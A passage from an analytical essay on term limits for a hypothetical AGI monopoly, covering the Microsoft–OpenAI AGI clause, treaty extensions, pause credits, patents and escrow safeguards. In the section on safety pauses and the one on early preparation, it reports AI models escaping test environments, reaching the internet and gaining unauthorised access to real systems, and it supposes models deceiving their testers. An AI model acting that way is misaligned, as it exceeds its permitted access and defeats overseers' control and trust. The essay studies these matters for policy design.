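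| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for other companies' software only through Azure until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, though products normally appear on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October agreement, OpenAI could no longer end the rights alone, because an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models would run until 2032 whatever happened, but its exclusivity would still end with AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Forethought's draft has the same kind of double limit.

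Microsoft gained these years as part of a larger deal. It supported OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, and won the freedom to pursue AGI itself. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, but no longer had to offer Microsoft the first chance to supply its computing. Like Watt in 1775, Microsoft obtained a longer term for technology that partly existed already, though it needed only OpenAI's consent rather than Parliament's.

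In February 2026 the companies said that their definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. In April they made the revenue payments independent of "OpenAI's technology progress" and ended the exclusivity without waiting for AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. No right or payment in the published April terms depends on AGI, although neither company said outright that the clause was dead, and neither mentioned the research methods in its April statement.

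Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in exchange for other benefits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells OpenAI's products. Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, telling investors that the company would have a leading model "royalty-free" until 2032 and intended to exploit it fully. OpenAI gained the right to sell through Microsoft's cloud competitors, such as Amazon, and a cap on its total revenue payments to Microsoft.

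The parties kept an AGI trigger while AGI seemed distant, and replaced it with calendar dates before anyone had to apply it. This is only one contract, and OpenAI's wish to sell on other clouds may have mattered more than worry about defining AGI. Still, the case shows that a dominant partner will sometimes accept an earlier end to exclusivity if the other side has something to offer, as the United States did with Intelsat. It also shows how easily two parties can move an end date in either direction when nobody else has to agree.

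The April terms still appear to be in force. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'OpenAI Is Going To Eat Microsoft Alive' Remark Returns*, published in November 2026, describes no later amendment. Microsoft still earns money from OpenAI after the end of exclusivity. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that commercial agreements with OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to the end of September, almost 11 per cent of its total sales. Microsoft did not disclose how much of this came from cloud services and how much from the revenue payments due to stop after 2030.

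## How could an AGI developer stretch a fixed monopoly?

Researchers have published very little on term limits for an AI monopoly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) comes closest and examines how an agreement that restricts every developer should end. Most of what follows is therefore inference from copyrights and drug patents, applied to a hypothetical case.

Suppose that in year 0 a group of governments signs a treaty giving one company the sole right to train AI above a computing limit that any AGI would exceed. The right expires after seven years, and from then on anyone may train such systems, subject to ordinary safety law. The company wants to keep rivals out for longer.

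### Changing the treaty

In year 6, the company could ask the member governments for more time, much as Watt asked Parliament. The company can't change the seven-year limit on its own, but the members can rewrite almost any term of a treaty if they all agree.

Governments voting on an extension might also profit from approving it, because a treaty like Forethought's draft would give them a share of the profits. Congress had no comparable share in copyright owners' royalties when it extended copyright terms in 1998.

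Finke points out that a fixed expiry date gives everyone with a stake in renewal a moment to lobby for it. Renewal turned out differently for two nuclear treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises only five countries as nuclear powers, had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended by no more than five years. The two countries extended it in February 2021, two days before it would have run out, and it has since expired. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty's text allowed a permanent extension, which probably mattered, although Russia had also suspended its participation in New START before the end.

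### Claiming credit for safety pauses

A company that pauses training for safety reasons could ask for the time back, as drug companies do for testing and review. Suppose it pauses for two years and then waits a year while a regulator reviews its next model. If the treaty copied the American patent formula, it would add half the pause and the whole review to the company's term, two years in total.

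| Rule | Time added | Right ends | Time outside pause and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | None | Year 7 | 4 years |
| Half the pause, all the review | 2 years | Year 9 | 6 years |
| The same, with a ceiling of eight years in total | 1 year | Year 8 | 5 years |
| All of both | 3 years | Year 10 | 7 years |

There is a good argument for some credit, because a fixed end date penalizes caution, most severely near the end. A company that finds a dangerous flaw at the start of year 6 has one year left, and a nine-month pause would use up three-quarters of it.

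Developers already pause training for safety without any such reward. In August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also halted some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after eleven days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

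At half credit, an eleven-day pause would earn five and a half days and a six-week pause would earn three weeks. A company would need more than seventeen six-week pauses to earn a year, so a treaty that credited only pauses like those of 2026 would add little time. The two-year pause in the example is far longer than any pause these companies have taken voluntarily.

These cases also show how hard it would be to decide which pauses should earn credit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its September pause to strengthen its defences, but its own configuration error had made the pause necessary. Anthropic said that no incident had prompted its November delay. American patent law subtracts delays that an applicant causes, and a similar rule here would give credit to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Such a rule would also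 give companies a reason to hide accidents and call the pauses precautions, even though the rule sounds fair.

Many pauses also stop only some of a developer's work. Anthropic used its six-week pause to move technical employees to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. A holder that trained ten models in seven years could claim 140 extra days for such waits, even though its other work continued throughout.

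The larger objection is that a pause would harm a monopolist much less than it harms these companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A sole legal developer would have no such competitor. It could also keep selling its existing models, whereas a drug company usually can't sell a drug during its trials. Patent term restoration compensates for lost sales, and a paused AGI developer might lose few.

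*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt the need for full credit. It models a pause that rival countries agree to, in which the follower learns partly from the leader. The follower has less to learn as the gap closes, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

The same model implies a limit on how long a pause can last. Computing power keeps growing while training stops, so a country that secretly resumes can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the others have less time to respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. A two-year pause would be too long in the main example and barely short enough with the safety research. The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions, but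 a treaty that paid a company to pause for two years might be paying for a pause its members could not sustain.

### New models and AI-made inventions

The company would probably release several models within seven years. If each one started its own seven-year term, a model released in year 6 would have protection until year 13. Successive approvals for rare diseases have extended drug exclusivity in a similar way.

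The effect would depend on what the later rights covered. A right over the year-6 model alone would leave entrants free to train their own systems, but a right over every system with the same abilities would in effect extend the original monopoly. The company might argue for the broader right by claiming that its newest models are superintelligence, a different technology that the original treaty didn't cover.

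The developer could also seek ordinary patents on inventions made by its AI. A patent filed in year 6 lasts until year 26, nineteen years after the exclusive right ends. A developer whose systems do much of the world's research could file thousands of patents on chips, training methods and robots, and entrants would have the same odds as a generic drug maker facing a patent thicket. American law is an obstacle for now, because the Federal Circuit held in *Thaler v Vidal* (2022) that an inventor must be human. The developer would have to show that its employees had contributed enough to each invention, or persuade Congress to change the law.

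Forethought's draft treaty gives the project ownership of all intellectual property in its work, including the models, and sets no end date for this ownership. Transferring the rights to a private company or releasing a model's weights would require a two-thirds vote. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

### Safety approvals that rivals cannot get

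Entrants might be free to build AGI in year 7 but still need a licence. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* describes a system in which the US government would license frontier AI hardware and the creation and release of new systems. In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wanted rules to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

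Rules like these would apply to every developer, and there are good reasons for them. But after a seven-year monopoly, only one company would have trained such a system. If the regulator required test results from a comparable model before approving training, an entrant could not supply them, because it would need approval to train that model too. The regulator would probably also have designed its tests around the holder's methods, since it would have seen no others.

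The problem would be worse under Forethought's draft, which makes the project itself the licensing body. A member that wanted to train a model above the limit would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research, the ability the member would most need to catch up.

Even an honest licensing system could add years to the monopoly if entrants had to wait for expiry before they started. Finke reports that the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre is twelve months, and that the quickest frontier facility so far took about four. Suppose an entrant starts building at expiry in year 7, takes a year to finish, trains a model for six months and then waits a year for approval. It reaches the market in year 9.5, although nobody has extended the exclusive right. If it built in four months instead, it would still arrive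 only shortly before year 9.

### Keeping weights, chips and know-how

The company would not have to publish its weights or explain how it trained them when its exclusive right ended. Wyeth's secret extraction process helped protect Premarin for decades after the drug's patents expired, and an AGI developer would have far more to keep secret. A competitor can buy a pill and analyse it, but can usually study an AI model only by sending it questions and examining the answers.

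The company might also have bought most of the available chips years in advance. Under Forethought's draft, countries outside the project cannot buy frontier chips, even if they respect the training limit. If that rule outlasted the monopoly, such a country could have the legal right to build AGI in year 7 but lack the hardware.

Some economists and antitrust scholars think AI may be a natural monopoly, an industry in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. Training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, and a company with more users can collect more data to improve its next model. If so, ending the exclusive right might change little. Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this view in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, and today's close competition between several developers gives them some support. But no legal monopoly blocked those developers as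 they grew, so their success is weak evidence about whether anyone could catch a company that had been alone in the field for seven years.

### What one more year would be worth

At 7 per cent interest, a copyright extension that began after eighty years was worth 224 times as much when the original term expired as when the work was created. Over seven years, the factor is only about 1.6 (1.07⁷).

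An AGI developer would already care about an eighth year of exclusive rights when it signed. If the right earned the same amount every year, the extra year would raise its value at signing by about 11 per cent, compared with a third of one per cent for the twenty years that Congress added to copyright in 1998. Offering a longer term at the start could therefore encourage investment, unlike granting an extension in year 6.

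Growth matters more than discounting. If the right earned $1 billion in its first year and the income doubled annually, it would earn $127 billion over a seven-year term and $128 billion in the eighth year, so a one-year extension would bring in more than the whole original term.

Uncertainty makes the case for lobbying late much stronger than the interest rate alone would. A company that gave itself a one-in-ten chance of earning that income would count only a tenth of it when it signed. By the end of year 7 it would know it had succeeded, and the extra year would be worth about 10 × 1.6 = 16 times as much as at signing.

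AI could also become much more capable in a year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute in May for a stricter success rate, are closer to four months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time averaged about seven months.

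| Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 times |
| 4 months | 8 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times |

At the middle rate, a model that could handle a sixteen-hour task would be followed a year later by one that could handle a 128-hour task, or about three working weeks. METR considers its measurements above sixteen hours unreliable, and nobody knows whether the trend will last until such a right expires. The ability to do longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into income or power. But the rate could rise. WPXI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that continued, the final year of a monopoly would bring more progress than any earlier year.

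Developers' current leads are short by comparison. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A one-year extension would be at least as long as that lead.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Most drugs have substitutes, so a patient who cannot afford one arthritis drug may be able to take another. The price of a drug also does not affect what a carpenter charges. But AGI could do almost any cognitive work, so customers would have few alternatives to a sole supplier, and most other industries would depend on that supplier.

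Unlike a drug company, an AGI developer might also become able to overpower the court that rules against it. In Forethought's speculative scenario, an AGI project becomes a world government, which includes disarming other countries or using sabotage, persuasion or force to stop them from building their own systems. A private company is the least likely holder to reach that position, because its government starts with far more physical power and can monitor and take control of the company. The other treaty members would then have to trust that government to enforce the expiry date against a company on its own territory.

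If Forethought is right about the danger, a safeguard that first takes effect in year 7 may come too late. Even without such a shift in power, ordinary enforcement might be too slow. The European Commission fined AstraZeneca twelve years after the company filed misleading applications, which is longer than the entire term of a seven-year right.

Drug patents also leave potential competitors in business. A generic maker can sell other drugs while it waits for a patent to expire, and it learns from what the patent discloses. AI developers outside a monopoly are in an even better position now. Finke estimates that the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, and several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

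In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. A treaty banning outside development would stop much of that research, and secrecy would prevent much of the learning. Hausenloy and colleagues would let outside researchers keep studying fundamental safety problems, which would preserve some expertise. But nobody outside would have trained a frontier model for seven years, and many of the people who once knew how would have joined the holder or left the field.

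### If AGI is still unsafe in year 7

A patent expires whether or not the invention is dangerous, because other laws deal with the danger. But if governments create an AGI monopoly mainly for safety, the best reason to extend it would be that the safety problems remain unsolved.

No one can rule this out in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that scientists disagree about how hard it will be to align powerful AI (make it behave as people intend). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a long halt to developing such AI and warns that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough. If the holder's models were still deceiving their testers in year 7, admitting several competitors could restart a race, now with systems much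 more dangerous than those of year 0.

This is a strong argument for keeping the limit on training, but a weaker one for keeping the monopoly. If nobody can build AGI safely, the holder should stop too. The holder should keep its exclusive right only if it can work safely and others cannot, and someone other than the holder would have to establish that.

If the monopoly lasted as long as the safety problems did, the holder would also have mixed motives, because solving them would end its income. Finke warns that someone might spend resources on keeping an AI agreement in force after development had become safe, or even cause AI incidents to stop it from being relaxed. Briefly extending the training limit for everyone, including the holder, would provide time for more safety research without making the delay as profitable.

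### Safeguards and their costs

**A total ceiling.** The treaty could state that the exclusive right ends in year 8, whatever credits, new models or amendments the company relies on. The ceiling would have to cover every source of extra time. America's fourteen-year ceiling limits only the restored patent, so secondary patents often last beyond it. The drawback is that a company that had reached the ceiling would get no credit for another pause, just when its models were most capable. The date might also arrive before anyone was ready to compete safely.

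**A single extension.** Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI should last five years, with the option to add two more if the parties have not agreed on conditions for relaxing it. A seven-year monopoly could similarly allow one extra year. Allowing only one extension would prevent the repeated short extensions that kept American copyrights in force from 1962 to 1976. But everyone would know the maximum, and the holder would probably ask for all of it. If a serious danger appeared in the last month of the extension, the members would have to break their own rule or let the right expire.

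**A decision by non-holders.** Governments and people with no share in the profits could decide on any extension, and the right would end unless they acted. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models in an American AGI project. A similar board could rule on extensions, though after a long monopoly most qualified experts would have worked for the holder. Finke expects governments to resist giving an expert council the final word, because they might disagree with it about which risks matter. Countries outside the project would be more independent, but some might vote to end the monopoly just to get the technology, even if it were unsafe.

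The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any signatory end the whole treaty after about fourteen years, with two years' notice, which is the opposite of a veto over change. A similar clause would stop the largest owner from prolonging an AGI monopoly by refusing to negotiate, but it would also let the most reckless member end the arrangement for everyone. Japan gave the notice that ended the naval treaty.

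**Scope defined by function.** The treaty could grant one right over all systems able to do the work of AGI, with one end date, so that a new model or name would not start another term. Europe's reform does something similar by making all rare-disease approvals of the same ingredient share one period. This would broaden the AGI monopoly while it lasted, because the right would cover rival methods not yet invented in year 0. The right would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors can count computing operations, but as Finke notes, nobody has yet defined levels of AI capability in a way that developers could not game.

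AGI entrants could be allowed to prepare under supervision before the monopoly ends, just as generic makers may test a drug before its patent expires. Under the earlier assumptions, an entrant needs two and a half years for construction, training and review, so it would have to begin in year 4.5 to be ready in year 7. It could build its data centre first and train the full model under supervision near the end.

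Early preparation poses a much greater security risk here than it does for drugs, because an AI model, unlike a test batch of pills, could copy itself or break into a computer. Each entrant would add more trained staff, another data centre and eventually another set of weights that could be stolen, and it might secretly start a full training run before the date. Supervision would not remove the risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during safety evaluations because an outside company had misconfigured its test environment. Starting later would reduce these risks, but each month of delay would extend the monopoly by a month.

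**Escrow of weights and know-how.** The company could deposit its weights, training methods and safety research with an independent body, which would release them to approved entrants in year 7. This would do more than any other safeguard to prevent a monopoly based on secrecy. It would also create a second place from which a spy could steal the world's most powerful model. Splitting an encrypted copy between several countries might reduce that risk, if it is technically feasible. Once an entrant had the weights, nobody could be sure of getting every copy back, and the entrant might remove the model's safeguards.

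The escrow body could release an older model instead. If the length of tasks that AI can handle kept doubling every four months, a two-year-old model would handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long as the newest model could. The older model would be safer to share but much less useful to a competitor. The written know-how might be more useful than the old weights, but the company would have a strong incentive to leave out anything its engineers had never written down, and the escrow body would have trouble noticing the gaps until an entrant tried to use the documents.
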